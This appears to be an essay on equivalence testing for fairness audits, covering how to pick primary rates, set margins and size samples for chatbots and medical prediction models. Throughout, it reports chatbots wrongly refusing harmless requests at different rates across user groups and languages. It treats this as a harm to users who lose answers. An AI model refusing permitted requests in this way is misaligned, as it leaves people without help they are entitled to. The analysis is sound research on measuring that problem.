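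Some audits vary the user and the target together, which can hide differences in how a model treats each. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026) gave 24 models requests for help with gaining power or taking it from someone else, such as winning a promotion that displaces a superior, and then swapped the nationalities of the user and the target. When the user was on the American side and the target on the Chinese side, the refusal rate averaged over models differed by at most 1.7 points from the rate with those roles reversed. But Martorell and colleagues also estimated the two effects separately, and found that models refused more often if the user came from China or one of its allies, and also if the target did. In the control requests, which shifted nobody's power, these effects cancelled out. It is safer to change one nationality at a time, because an auditor who only swapped the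 pair could wrongly conclude that nationality makes no difference.

### Which language the request is in

Auditors usually compare languages by translating the same prompts. A pass then covers translated prompts, which may differ from what native speakers would write.

Averaging over models can also hide differences between groups. Martorell and colleagues translated their requests into seven languages and found that the refusal rate averaged over models varied by at most five points between languages. Individual models' rates varied far more than chance would explain, but different models rarely refused the same languages most, so the differences largely cancelled out. An average over many models therefore doesn't show whether the one chatbot a person is using treats Hindi and English alike.

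A model can look safe in a language because it barely understands that language. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined 200 small-model answers in Chinese and Hindi that an automated judge had labelled non-harmful. Only 40.0% were genuine refusals. In another 51.5%, the model had objected to the language or failed to produce a usable answer.

Refusal rates can mislead in the same way. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that GPT-4o Mini's refusal rate was 46 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English, but warns that the model may not have understood the requests. The study recommends reporting how often a model understands a request alongside any refusal or harm rate. This is nearly essential for an equivalence test. Without it, a chatbot that declines harmful requests in English but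 produces nonsense in Yoruba could pass on harm rate, and its developer could advertise equal safety to Yoruba speakers even though the chatbot is of little use to them.

### Harmless and harmful requests need separate tests

Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot 10,000 requests about each of two groups, of which 8,000 are harmless and 2,000 are harmful.

| | Group A refused | Group B refused | 90% interval for B minus A, in points |
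|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests | 400 of 8,000 (5%) | 800 of 8,000 (10%) | 4.3 to 5.7 |
| Harmful requests | 1,800 of 2,000 (90%) | 1,400 of 2,000 (70%) | −22.0 to −18.0 |
| All requests | 2,200 of 10,000 (22%) | 2,200 of 10,000 (22%) | −1.0 to 1.0 |

The chatbot passes the test on the pooled refusal rate with an equivalence margin of two percentage points. But compared with requests about group A, harmless requests about group B are twice as likely to be refused, and harmful requests about group B are three times as likely to be fulfilled. Collecting more data would only make the misleading pass more certain.

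*The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* measured how often 21 openly available models wrongly refused harmless prompts and how often they gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. It used more than seven million responses and found almost no correlation between the two rates across models (r = −0.032). On one benchmark, the Indian model Airavata wrongly refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of harmful ones, while the rates for Qwen-2.5-7B were 0.8% and 0.16%.

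The same group can also have high rates of both errors. On a large collection of statements about 13 groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about Jewish people, its highest rate for any group. Its harm rate for prompts about Jewish people was also its second highest, though only 0.19%.

A pooled rate can err in the other direction as well, showing a gap where the chatbot treats the groups identically. If it refuses 5% of harmless and 90% of harmful requests about both groups, but 20% of the requests about one group are harmful and 30% of those about the other, the pooled refusal rates are 22% and 30.5%. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* tries to correct for this. For each group, it recalculates the refusal rate as if the group's prompts had the same share of toxic ones as the whole collection, and subtracts the result from the observed rate. If the model refuses a share $r_T$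 of the group's toxic prompts and $r_H$ of its harmless ones, and toxic prompts make up a share $q_g$ of the group's prompts and $q$ of the whole collection, the difference works out to

$$(r_T - r_H)(q_g - q)$$

The paper reports differences of up to 1.16 points for Llama-3-8B and 2.16 points for the European model Teuken, although its group-by-group figures for Teuken reach only 0.88. The second factor depends only on the mix of prompts, so these differences don't measure gaps between groups. Suppose 52% of a group's prompts were toxic, compared with 50% in the whole collection, and the model refused 60% of toxic and 10% of harmless prompts. The difference would be one point even if the model treated every group identically. It would be zero if the group's mix matched the collection's, however badly the model treated the group. The paper nevertheless describes positive values in one place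 as over-protection. An auditor who wants to compare groups should compare the adjusted rates or, more simply, test harmless and toxic prompts separately.

The paper does report each group's harm rate on toxic prompts, precisely enough to show whether some models pass. Airavata's harm rate was 8.99% for prompts about people with mental disabilities and 2.58% for prompts about Asian people. If about half of each group's prompts were toxic, as in the whole collection, the 90% interval for the gap runs from about 5.9 to 7.0 points, so Airavata clearly fails with a two-point margin. For Qwen-2.5-72B, no group's harm rate exceeded 0.02%, so the gaps are almost certainly below a tenth of a point and the model would pass with almost any sensible margin.

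The data could support a claim of sameness for some models on one rate, though the paper never declared a margin. The claim would be narrow because the prompts about different groups are different texts, so a gap might come from the texts, and because the harm rate depends heavily on which model does the grading. The paper also concludes that models protect disabled people least, but its figures show this only for Airavata. In every other model, at least one other group had a harm rate as high as either disability group's.

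### Equality on every rate is usually impossible

An auditor usually has to choose which rates must be equal across groups, because no system can make all of them equal. Some rates depend on how common the outcome is in each group as well as on how the system treats people.

Watson and colleagues illustrate this with the model that predicts whether colorectal cancer will return. In the data, the cancer returned in 13.1% of non-White patients and 9.5% of White patients. Suppose that in both groups the model flags 92.7% of patients whose cancer will return (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 30.1% of those whose cancer will not (its specificity).

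Of 1,000 non-White patients, 131 will have a recurrence, and the model flags 121 of them. It also wrongly flags 607 of the other 869. A flag is therefore correct for 121 of 728 patients, or 16.7%. Of 1,000 White patients, the model correctly flags 88 and wrongly flags 633, so a flag is correct for 12.2%. This share is called the positive predictive value. In general, if a fraction $p$ of the group has the outcome,

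$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - p)}$$

The ratio between the groups is 1.36, outside the margin of 0.80 to 1.25 that Watson and colleagues use. On this rate the model does better for non-White patients. But among patients it clears, the cancer returns in 3.5% of non-White and 2.5% of White patients, a ratio of 1.42, so here the model does worse for non-White patients. A larger sample would not help show equivalence, because the true ratios are outside the margin. Changing the model to equalise these two rates would make its sensitivity or specificity differ between the groups.

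The exceptions are groups with the same base rate (the share of people with the outcome) and degenerate cases such as a model that never makes mistakes. An equivalence test allows small differences, so groups with slightly different base rates can still pass. In another of Watson and colleagues' calculations, base rates of 25% and 30% gave a ratio of 0.89 for positive predictive value, which was inside the margin. But the chance of passing fell from 80% to 41% with the same number of patients, because the true ratio was much closer to the edge of the margin.

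The same arithmetic applies to chatbots. Suppose a chatbot refuses 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones from everyone, but 20% of one group's requests are harmful and 10% of another's. About 18% of its refusals to the first group are mistakes, compared with 33% of its refusals to the second. Evaluators who compare these percentages will conclude that the chatbot is unfair to the second group, while those who compare the share of harmless requests refused will conclude that it treats the groups alike, though neither calculation is wrong.

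### Naming the primary rate

No system can be expected to pass every comparison, so the auditor has to name one or two primary rates in advance. Watson and colleagues recommend choosing them by the consequences of the model's errors. If a missed cancer does the most harm, the primary rate should be sensitivity or the rate of missed cases. If unnecessary follow-up is the greater burden, it should be specificity, the false-positive rate or positive predictive value. An insurer that uses a model to approve treatments in advance would do the most harm by denying them to patients who qualify, so an audit should compare how often that happens in each group.

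For a chatbot, the choice of groups and rate can depend on whom each error harms. When the chatbot refuses a harmless request, the person asking goes without an answer, so the groups should be groups of users and the primary rate should be the refusal rate on harmless requests. When it writes demeaning content, it harms the people it describes, so the groups should be the targets of that content and the primary rate should be the harm rate on harmful requests. A developer who claims both kinds of fairness should have to pass both tests. Requiring both doesn't make a wrongful pass more likely, for the same reason that two one-sided tests need no correction.

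Some errors don't fit neatly into either case. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice about medicine doses, the user is the one at risk, so an audit that compares groups of users should measure the harm rate as well as the refusal rate. A comparison of languages should report both the harm rate and the share of harmless requests that get a usable answer.

Other rates are still worth publishing with their intervals, since a large gap in one may reveal a problem nobody anticipated. But they should not replace a primary rate that failed the equivalence test, because a developer with ten rates to choose from can usually find one that passes.

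The declaration has to be specific enough that two auditors would count the same responses. "Equal refusal rates by race" is too vague; a usable version might be "the share of harmless medical questions in English that the chatbot does not answer, counting evasions as non-answers, compared between prompts that are identical except for stating that the user is Black or White."

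## Setting the margin before seeing the data

Once the auditor has fixed the groups and the primary rate, someone has to decide how large a gap is acceptable. Whoever sets a margin of two percentage points on wrongful refusals is making a value judgment that up to 20 extra refusals per 1,000 harmless requests from one group are acceptable. If that group sends a million harmless requests a month, the margin allows up to 20,000 extra refusals in that time.

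Working out what one user would notice helps in choosing the margin. If the refusal rate for harmless requests is 6% for one group and 8% for another, a gap of two points, someone who sends 50 such requests a month will get about three refusals in the first group and four in the second. One more refusal a month is a nuisance if rephrasing the request usually works. The same two-point gap matters more for harmful answers. If the rates are 0.5% and 2.5%, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer in 50 is about 22% for a user in the first group and 72% for a user in the second, treating answers as independent.

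### Differences, ratios and odds ratios

A margin can limit the difference between two rates, their ratio or their odds ratio. The odds of a refusal are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a chatbot refuses 10% of one group's harmless requests and 6% of another's, the difference is 4 percentage points, the ratio is 1.67, and the odds ratio is (0.10/0.90)/(0.06/0.94), or 1.74.

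The table shows the range of rates a typical margin on each scale would allow the second group, given the reference group's rate.

| Reference group's rate | Difference of up to 2 points | Ratio of 0.80 to 1.25 | Odds ratio of 0.80 to 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0% to 2.5% | 0.40% to 0.63% | 0.40% to 0.62% |
| 6% | 4% to 8% | 4.8% to 7.5% | 4.9% to 7.4% |
| 50% | 48% to 52% | 40% to 62.5% | 44.4% to 55.6% |
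| 75% | 73% to 77% | 60% to 93.8% | 70.6% to 78.9% |
| 95% | 93% to 97% | 76% to 100% | 93.8% to 96.0% |

A two-percentage-point margin is strict when the harm rate is 50%, but at 0.5% it allows one group's rate to be five times another's. A ratio margin of 1.25 is strict at low rates and loose at high ones. It allows about one extra harmful answer per 1,000 when the rate is 0.5%, and 125 when the rate is 50%.

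Ratios also depend on whether the auditor counts successes or failures. The chatbot that refuses 10% of one group's requests and 6% of the other's answers 90% and 94% of them. The ratio of refusal rates is 1.67, which is outside a margin of 0.80 to 1.25, while the ratio of answer rates is 0.96, which is inside it. The size of the difference is four percentage points either way, and the odds ratio becomes its reciprocal, changing from 1.74 to 0.57.

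Watson and colleagues worked through an audit of a cancer model that finds 75% of cases in the reference group. If the margin of 0.80 to 1.25 applies to sensitivity, the model may find anywhere from 60% to 94% of cases in the other group. If it applies to the miss rate, which is 25% in the reference group, the other group's miss rate must be between 20% and 31%. They calculated the sample sizes assuming that the model is equally good for both groups, that a quarter of patients have the disease and that a quarter belong to the smaller group.

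| What the 0.80 to 1.25 margin applies to | Sensitivity allowed in the other group | Patients needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of sensitivities | 60% to 94% | 1,230 |
| Ratio of miss rates | 69% to 80% | 11,067 |
| Odds ratio | 71% to 79% | 19,672 |

The sample sizes follow a simple pattern. Statisticians analyze ratios on a logarithmic scale, where the margin has the same width in all three rows, so the number of patients depends only on how variable each estimate is. For a rate $p$, the variance of a log ratio is proportional to $(1-p)/p$, and the variance of a log odds ratio to $1/(p(1-p))$:

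$$\frac{0.25}{0.75} = \frac{1}{3} \qquad\qquad \frac{0.75}{0.25} = 3 \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{0.75 \times 0.25} = \frac{16}{3}$$

These are in the proportion 1 : 9 : 16, and so are the sample sizes. A developer therefore needs only a ninth of the data if it counts the cancers a model finds instead of the ones it misses, but a pass on that basis would also be compatible with a much larger gap. A declaration of only "within 0.80 to 1.25" leaves this choice open, so it should also specify the scale and which outcome the auditor will count.

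Base rates can also change after someone has set the margin. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) gives the example of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Fewer patients were dying as general care improved, so a margin based on the old difference in death rates would have become too generous. The agency switched to a ratio of death rates, which seemed more stable. Refusal rates vary a lot between chatbots, too. A two-percentage-point margin chosen for a model that refused 20% of requests would let one group's rate nearly double on a model that refused 2.4%, the overall rate Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found for GPT-6 Luna.

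For rare events, a ratio can make a very small difference look large. If a model gives harmful answers to 1 in 100,000 requests about one group and 3 in 100,000 about another, the ratio is 3, but the difference is only 2 in 100,000. A margin on the difference is usually easier to defend because it reflects how many people are affected, provided the auditor sets it for the harm rate they expect and checks what ratio it implies. For a harm rate near 0.5%, a margin of 0.1 percentage points would allow one extra harmful answer per 1,000 requests and a ratio of at most about 1.2. The auditor can also require a system to pass on both scales, so that the stricter margin applies.

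### The four-fifths rule

Many auditors take their margin from the four-fifths rule, which originated in US employment law. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964, federal agencies issued differing guidelines on the tests employers used to screen applicants. In 1978 the main agencies agreed on common guidelines, which included the rule. If an employer selected one group at less than four fifths of the rate of the most-selected group, the agencies generally treated this as evidence of adverse impact, and the employer had to show that the test was valid for the job.

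Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, emphasize that the agencies called the four-fifths rule a "rule of thumb" for directing enforcement and did not intend it to resolve individual complaints. Under the guidelines, a gap too small to violate the rule could still count as adverse impact if it was statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap might not count if the numbers were small. US courts have generally declined to treat the ratio as decisive, so an employer can lose a case with a ratio above 0.80 or win with one below it.

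Computer scientists then turned the rule into a measure of fairness. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) describe how researchers dropped the enforcement agencies from the definition, then the employment setting, and then replaced the most-selected group with the majority group, which is not always the best-off one. The researchers called the result "disparate impact", the term for the body of law on practices that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group. In the published version of the paper, Watkins and Chen (2024) argue that fairness software has increased the potential for harm by building in the rule.

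The rule's legal backing has also weakened. According to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026), President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to repeal their disparate-impact regulations, and the Justice Department has repealed its own. An auditor who borrows the 0.80 threshold can hardly claim it reflects current federal policy.

Even with full legal backing, 0.80 would be a strange choice of margin. In 1978, a ratio below 0.80 was a reason to start asking questions, whereas an equivalence test would treat evidence that the ratio is above 0.80 as a reason to stop. An agency with limited staff may sensibly pursue the worst employers first and ignore gaps below a certain size without believing that those gaps are acceptable.

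Raghavan and Kim also object that the rule's strictness depends on how selective the employer is. An employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants falls below the threshold, with a ratio of 0.75. An employer that hires 90% of white applicants and 73% of Black applicants passes, with a ratio of 0.81, even though it rejects 17 more applicants per hundred among Black applicants than among white applicants. They also point out that the ratio ignores sample size. A firm that hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women has the same ratio as one that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. An equivalence test solves this second problem. Even for the larger firm, the 90% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.44 to 1.01, so the result is inconclusive for both.

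Watson and colleagues use a margin of 0.80 in their calculations so that others can compare the results, but they warn against adopting it. In their example, a model finds 95 of 100 cancers in one group and 76 of 100 in another. The ratio is exactly 0.80, which the four-fifths rule tolerates, but the model misses 5 cancers per hundred in the first group and 24 in the second. They say this would probably be unacceptable both clinically and ethically. If the largest acceptable difference were 5 cancers per hundred, the margin would be 90/95, which they round to 0.95. Even then, the model could miss twice as many cancers in one group as in the other. The tighter margin would also require about 19 times as many patients, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the margin's logarithm.

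### Ways to justify a number

The auditor can set a better margin by first writing down what happens to a person who gets the wrong response, whether they can easily recover, and how many more such cases per thousand the margin would allow. The FDA generally requires stricter margins when a treatment failure is irreversible, such as death, and the same reasoning applies to chatbots. A margin of 20 extra refusals per thousand might be defensible for requests to polish a cover letter, but it is much harder to defend for questions about an overdose, where a user may not have time to rephrase.

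Drug regulators have the most developed procedure for turning such judgments into numbers. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers compare a new drug with an existing one, usually because giving patients a placebo would be unethical. The FDA sets the margin in two steps:

1. Estimate the whole benefit of the existing drug over a placebo from earlier trials, normally taking the low end of the 95% interval. The FDA calls this M1. A new drug that is worse than the existing one by M1 or more might have no effect at all.
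2. Decide how much of that benefit patients could acceptably lose. This is M2, which can't be larger than M1 and is usually the margin for the trial.

The FDA illustrates the method with reteplase, a treatment for heart attacks. Earlier trials showed that the existing drug, streptokinase, lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower limit of 2.1. The agency decided that a new drug had to keep at least half of the 2.1 points, so the margin was 1.05 points, or between 10 and 11 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. The reteplase trial ruled out an increase that large, and the FDA approved the drug.

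An auditor could adapt this method for harmful requests. Suppose a model gave harmful answers to 12% of requests to demean one group before safety training and 2% afterwards, a benefit of ten points. A second group with a harm rate of 12% after training would have none of the protection the first group gained. An auditor who wanted every group to have at least 90% of the benefit would set the margin at one point, allowing a harm rate of up to 3%.

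However, the fraction can't replace a judgment about harm. If training had reduced the harm rate from 60% to 2%, a tenth of the benefit would be 5.8 percentage points, and the second group's harm rate could be almost four times the first group's. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) makes the same point about drugs. An existing treatment's large effect doesn't make it acceptable for patients to lose a large part of that effect. The method also has no obvious counterpart for wrongful refusals, because refusing harmless requests has no benefit to take a fraction of.

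The two agencies disagree about how far practical limits should influence the margin. The FDA accepts that large heart-disease trials rarely aim to show that a new drug preserves more than half of the existing drug's effect, even where a stricter margin would be reasonable, because a stricter one would make the trials too big. The European draft says that when a trial of feasible size can't rule out an important difference, sponsors should admit that they can't demonstrate the claim, rather than choose "an arbitrary achievable margin". This position is easy to accept for chatbots, because running more test requests takes little effort. It is harder on developers of medical models, but widening the margin to fit the data would only hide that the data can't rule out an important difference.

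They also differ on whether other advantages can justify a wider margin. The FDA allows one if the new drug has, for example, fewer serious side effects. The European draft does not let a sponsor widen the margin at the planning stage on the basis of advantages it only expects. A chatbot developer might similarly argue that a somewhat larger gap is acceptable because the new model is safer overall. That argument is reasonable only if the group with the worse rate is also better off than before, which the developer can check by measuring that group's rate under both models.

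Affected groups should have a say in the margin. The European Medicines Agency recommends consulting experts or patient representatives, especially where clinical evidence is sparse. Questions about ratios are unlikely to get useful answers. Watson and colleagues suspect that even clinicians may not know how to reason about ratios, and suggest using concrete numbers instead, such as cancers found per hundred. An auditor of a chatbot could ask people how many extra refusals per thousand requests they would accept, and show them examples of refused requests. The people consulted may disagree with each other, or say that no gap is acceptable. The auditor still has to choose a margin, but can publish the disagreement alongside it.

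Another option is to adopt a tolerance that a regulator has already set. Huang and Hooker do this for insurance, using a 5% price gap from a draft Colorado regulation. The advantage is that the developer didn't choose the number, but the regulator chose it for a particular kind of harm. A tolerance for differences in insurance premiums doesn't help decide how many more racist jokes a chatbot may write about one group than about another.

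A statistical convention is the weakest justification for a margin. Watson and colleagues mention that some researchers use a standardized effect size of 0.1, which some regard as trivially small, but warn against applying such rules without thinking. The European Medicines Agency's older guideline likewise said that no rule could cover every clinical situation. By a common conversion, an effect size of 0.1 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.2. If the reference group's refusal rate is 50%, that margin allows a rate of 54.5% for the other group, or 45 extra refusals per thousand requests.

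The auditor should publish the margin and its justification before collecting data. The European draft strongly discourages choosing or changing a margin afterwards, because it is hard to convince anyone that the results did not influence the choice.

### The objection that a margin permits known disparities

Some people will object that any margin above zero lets a developer treat one group worse. A system can pass even when the disparity is beyond reasonable doubt. The FDA's guidance includes a case where the confidence interval shows that a new drug is worse than the old one, but the drug passes because the whole interval lies within the margin. The chatbot with refusal rates of 6.6% and 6.0% passed in the same way.

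Small gaps can also add up, both within one large system and across several. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that even a small bias may compound injustice when a system operates at a large scale, and they see this as an argument for strict margins. If ten services each refuse the same group one percentage point more often, all ten could pass with a two-point margin, and members of that group would be worse off on every service.

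A margin of zero would not work, because the null hypothesis would then be that the gap is zero or more in either direction. That is always true, so no amount of data could reject it. Going back to significance tests would still leave a tolerance, but one that depends on the sample size. A declared margin at least gives critics a specific number to dispute.

Passing the test also need not settle whether the remaining gap is acceptable. The European Medicines Agency says that meeting a non-inferiority margin does not automatically lead to a favorable decision on a drug, because regulators weigh all the evidence on benefits and risks. US employment law has a similar safeguard. Raghavan and Kim explain that an employer who has shown that a test is job-related can still lose if a less discriminatory alternative met its needs, though very few plaintiffs have won this way. An auditor could similarly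 require the developer to publish the direction and size of any remaining gap and to reduce it where there is a reasonably easy fix. A margin makes sense only for unintended disparities, so a small measured gap does not excuse a developer who deliberately instructed the system to treat a group worse.

These replies answer the claim that declaring a margin is wrong in principle better than they answer the worry about incentives. Raghavan and Kim describe developers who run statistical tests on a hiring model, remove the data that contribute to a significant difference and rebuild the model until it passes. Firms call this a good-faith effort, but it can also reduce their legal risk without addressing the underlying discrimination. A developer with a two-point margin has a similar reason to stop working on a gap once it is safely below two points. Lowering the margin with each new version of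 the system would preserve some of the incentive to keep reducing the gap.

### Reporting the smallest supported margin

Readers who disagree with the declared margin will want to know whether the system would have passed with a tighter one. The smallest supported margin answers that. For a difference *d* with standard error *s*, it is

$$m = |d| + 1.645\,s$$

The smallest supported margin is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% interval, and the system would have passed with any margin above it. For the chatbot that refused 10% of 100 requests in one group and 6% of 1,000 in the other, it is 9.1 points. It falls to 3.5 points with refusal rates of 8% and 6% on 1,000 and 10,000 requests, and to 1.0 point with rates of 6.6% and 6.0% on the largest samples.

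Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, used an equivalence test to study whether language models can tell when someone has altered their internal computations. Across more than 11,000 paired trials, the models' reports were almost exactly as accurate as guessing. Ferrara calculated the tightest margin the data would support, rather than fixing one in advance, so that the margin would not depend on the researcher's choice. It was 0.15 percentage points on a measure of how well the reports separated altered from unaltered runs.

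That works well for a scientific question about whether an effect exists, because readers can decide whether 0.15 points is close enough to zero. But it is a bad basis for releasing a system, because every dataset supports some margin, so no system could fail. A developer with the 100-request audit could truthfully announce that its chatbot is "statistically equivalent across groups within 9.1 points", and many readers would remember the claim of equivalence but not the margin.

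The European Medicines Agency points out that reading a conclusion off the observed interval amounts to repeating the test with smaller and smaller margins until it fails. This is harmless for a single comparison, and the developer's bound will be too low at most 5% of the time. But if the auditor can test a second comparison only after the first passes, the extra tests can raise the overall risk of a false claim unless the auditor has planned for them.

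A margin can also be calculated from the planned sample, before anyone sees the results. Watson and colleagues did this for the colorectal cancer model and found that, if its sensitivity was the same for both groups, it would have a 90% chance of passing with a margin of 0.918 to 1.089. This margin describes what the study could be expected to show, unlike the smallest supported margin, which is calculated from the results. Watson and colleagues recommend choosing the margin first, where possible, and then finding enough patients.

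## How many cases a small group needs

Once the margin is fixed, the auditor can work out how many cases would give a fair system a good chance of passing. A case is whatever the primary rate counts, such as a harmless request, a harmful request or a patient with a disease.

Suppose a chatbot refuses exactly 6% of harmless requests from each of two groups, and the margin is two percentage points. The observed gap *d* will rarely be exactly zero, and the chatbot passes only if both ends of the 90% interval lie inside the margin, which means

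$$|d| < \delta - 1.645\,s$$

If the true gap is zero, the observed gap falls within 1.28 standard errors of zero 80% of the time. So for 80% power, δ − 1.645*s* has to be at least 1.28*s*. With *n* requests from each group and a shared refusal rate *p*, the squared standard error is 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and solving for *n* gives

$$n = \frac{2p(1-p)(1.645 + 1.28)^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 0.06 \times 0.94 \times 8.56}{0.02^2} \approx 2{,}400$$

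Knopov and Shvai derive the same formula for repeated training runs, with the variance between runs in place of *p*(1 − *p*). Because the formula divides by the square of the margin, a one-point margin requires four times as many requests as a two-point margin. The number also depends on the refusal rate. With a two-point margin, the test requires about 6,900 requests per group if the chatbot refuses 20% of them, and about 10,700 if it refuses half.

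The auditor has to guess the refusal rate before collecting the data, usually from an earlier audit or a small pilot. A pilot estimate can be far off. If a pilot has six refusals in 100 requests, the estimated rate is 6%, but the true rate could easily be 11%, which would require about 4,200 requests per group. The auditor can plan from the upper confidence limit of the pilot's variance instead of the best estimate, an approach that substantially reduced the number of undersized studies in Knopov and Shvai's experiments.

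### When the true gap is not zero

The figure of 2,400 assumes that the chatbot treats the groups identically, which is optimistic. The table shows how many requests the audit needs for 80% power if the chatbot refuses 6% of one group's requests and slightly more of the other's.

| True gap, in points | Requests needed from each group |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,400 |
| 0.5 | 3,300 |
| 1.0 | 7,500 |
| 1.5 | 31,000 |
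| 1.8 | 198,000 |

Once the gap is more than about a quarter of the margin, the chatbot is very unlikely to miss the margin on the far side, so nearly all of the risk is at the near edge. The formula is then approximately

$$n = \frac{\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right](1.645 + 0.84)^2}{(\delta - |\Delta|)^2}$$

The sample-size formula divides by the squared distance between the true gap and the margin, so the required sample grows without limit as the gap approaches the margin. An auditor who expects a gap of about half the margin needs roughly three times as many requests as the zero-gap formula gives.

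When these formulas give a small sample size, the margin is usually loose. *Safety and validity of extracorporeal fenestration and in situ fenestration*, the protocol for a trial of two techniques for treating disease of the aorta, uses a similar formula and gets just 77 patients per group. It assumes that 3.8% of patients die within 30 days under either technique and sets a margin of 10 percentage points. One technique's death rate could be more than three times the other's and still fall within that margin. Each group would also have only about three expected deaths, too few for the normal approximation behind the formula to work well.

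### The smaller group sets the limit

When the groups differ in size, the standard error of the gap is

$$s = \sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_{\text{small}}} + \frac{1}{n_{\text{large}}}\right)}$$

Adding requests from the larger group shrinks only the second fraction. Suppose the auditor has 300 requests from the smaller group and an unlimited number from the larger one, and the observed refusal rate is 6% in both. The 90% interval still extends 2.3 points either way, so the chatbot cannot pass with a two-point margin. The auditor would need about 380 requests from the smaller group for the chatbot to have any chance of passing, and about 1,200 for an 80% chance.

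Real audits need somewhat more cases, since the larger group is finite. With 10,000 requests from the larger group, the smaller one needs about 1,370 for 80% power. The earlier audit of 1,000 and 10,000 requests would have passed a perfectly fair chatbot about 63% of the time.

Many groups in existing datasets are below these sizes. In Roy and colleagues' benchmark of synthetic patients, the median group had 308 patients in the test data, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30. If the rate being tested were 6%, more than half of these groups would be too small to pass with a margin of two percentage points, however well the model performed on them.

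Watson and colleagues calculated the total number of patients needed to show that a disease-detecting model has the same sensitivity in two groups. They varied only the smaller group's share of patients, keeping the margin of 0.80 to 1.25 and the other assumptions from their earlier example. They did the same for positive predictive value.

| Smaller group's share of patients | Total for sensitivity | Total for positive predictive value |
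|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,600 | 5,100 |
| 25% | 1,200 | 2,500 |
| 50% | 900 | 1,800 |

An audit that samples people at random gets few of them from a small group, and this can hide a serious problem. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) considers a system that fails in 15% of cases from one group and 2% of all other cases, when the limit is 5%. If the group makes up 1% of cases, the overall failure rate is only about 2.1%. A random audit of 400 cases would certify the system 85% of the time, and an audit of 1,600 would almost always certify it. Checking the small group separately would take about 312 of its cases, and a random audit would have to include 31,200 cases to find that many. (This is a test of each group against a fixed limit, which takes less data than comparing two groups.)

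### Dividing the sample between groups

The auditor can avoid such large totals by sampling each group separately. For the chatbot with a 6% refusal rate and a two-point margin, a random sample of traffic would need about 122,000 requests if the smaller group sent 1% of them. A sample with equal numbers from each group would need about 4,800 in total.

*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* gives the general rule, which survey statisticians call Neyman allocation. To estimate the gap most precisely with a fixed number of requests, the auditor should sample each group in proportion to the standard deviation of its responses. For a refusal rate *p*, this is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*), so groups with equal rates should get equal samples. If the rates were 10% and 6%, 56% of the sample would go to the group with the higher rate. An even split is usually good enough,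 since in this example it would need only about 1% more requests for the same precision.

The tutorial is about detecting unfairness, so its null hypothesis is that the gap is within a tolerance, and its sample sizes give a high chance of showing that the gap is larger. It notes that internal auditors might prefer to swap the hypotheses so that they can conclude a model is fair. The allocation rule also applies to an equivalence test, because both tests have more power when the standard error is smaller. The sample-size formulas do not apply, because they use the distance from the tolerance to a presumed unacceptable gap, while an equivalence test needs the distance from an acceptable gap to the margin.

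An even split is also cheapest only if cases from each group cost the same, which is roughly true of test prompts but seldom of patients. If recruiting someone from the smaller group costs nine times as much, the cheapest design has three times as many people from the larger group, because the best ratio of group sizes is the square root of the cost ratio. For the chatbot's rate and margin, that is about 1,600 people from the smaller group and 4,800 from the larger one.

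### Only some cases count

A large dataset can contain few cases that bear on the primary rate. Sensitivity depends only on patients who have the disease, so Watson and colleagues' totals rise steeply as the disease gets rarer. With a quarter of patients in the smaller group, an audit of sensitivity needs about 600 patients if half of them have the disease, 1,200 if a quarter do, 3,100 if 10% do and 30,700 if 1% do. Each of these samples contains only about 300 patients with the disease. An audit of specificity, which depends on healthy patients, needs 300 to 600 patients across the same range.

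An auditor who compares harm rates in a chatbot's real traffic has the same problem. If only 1% of requests are harmful, the auditor has to collect about 100 requests to get one harmful one. The auditor can avoid this by writing the harmful requests instead of collecting them.

Watson and colleagues also applied their calculations to two published cancer models, assuming that each model performs equally well in both groups. For the model that predicts colorectal cancer recurrence, the data gave high power for sensitivity, specificity and three other rates, limited power for positive predictive value, and essentially no power for two more rates, including the miss rate.

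A ratio of miss rates needs far more data than a ratio of sensitivities, as in the earlier example. About 11% of the 4,230 patients had a recurrence, and the model missed 7.3% of those, or about 16 recurrences among non-White patients and 18 among White patients. Even if the observed miss rates were identical, the 90% interval for their ratio would run from about 0.58 to 1.72. Getting 80% power with the same margin would take about 78,000 patients.

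The small number of patients of Asian ancestry, about 89, limited the tests of the model that detects *EGFR* mutations in lung cancer. The tests had high power for specificity and both predictive values, but little or none for sensitivity and the four error rates. A developer could use these data to support a claim that the model correctly identifies patients without the mutation equally reliably in both groups, but not to show that it finds the mutation equally often in patients who have it.

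### Rare harms

Chatbots give seriously harmful answers much less often than they wrongly refuse harmless requests. When the harm rate is very low, the precision of the ratio between two groups depends almost entirely on the number of harmful answers. If the auditor sees *a* of them in one group and *b* in the other, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{a} + \frac{1}{b}}$$

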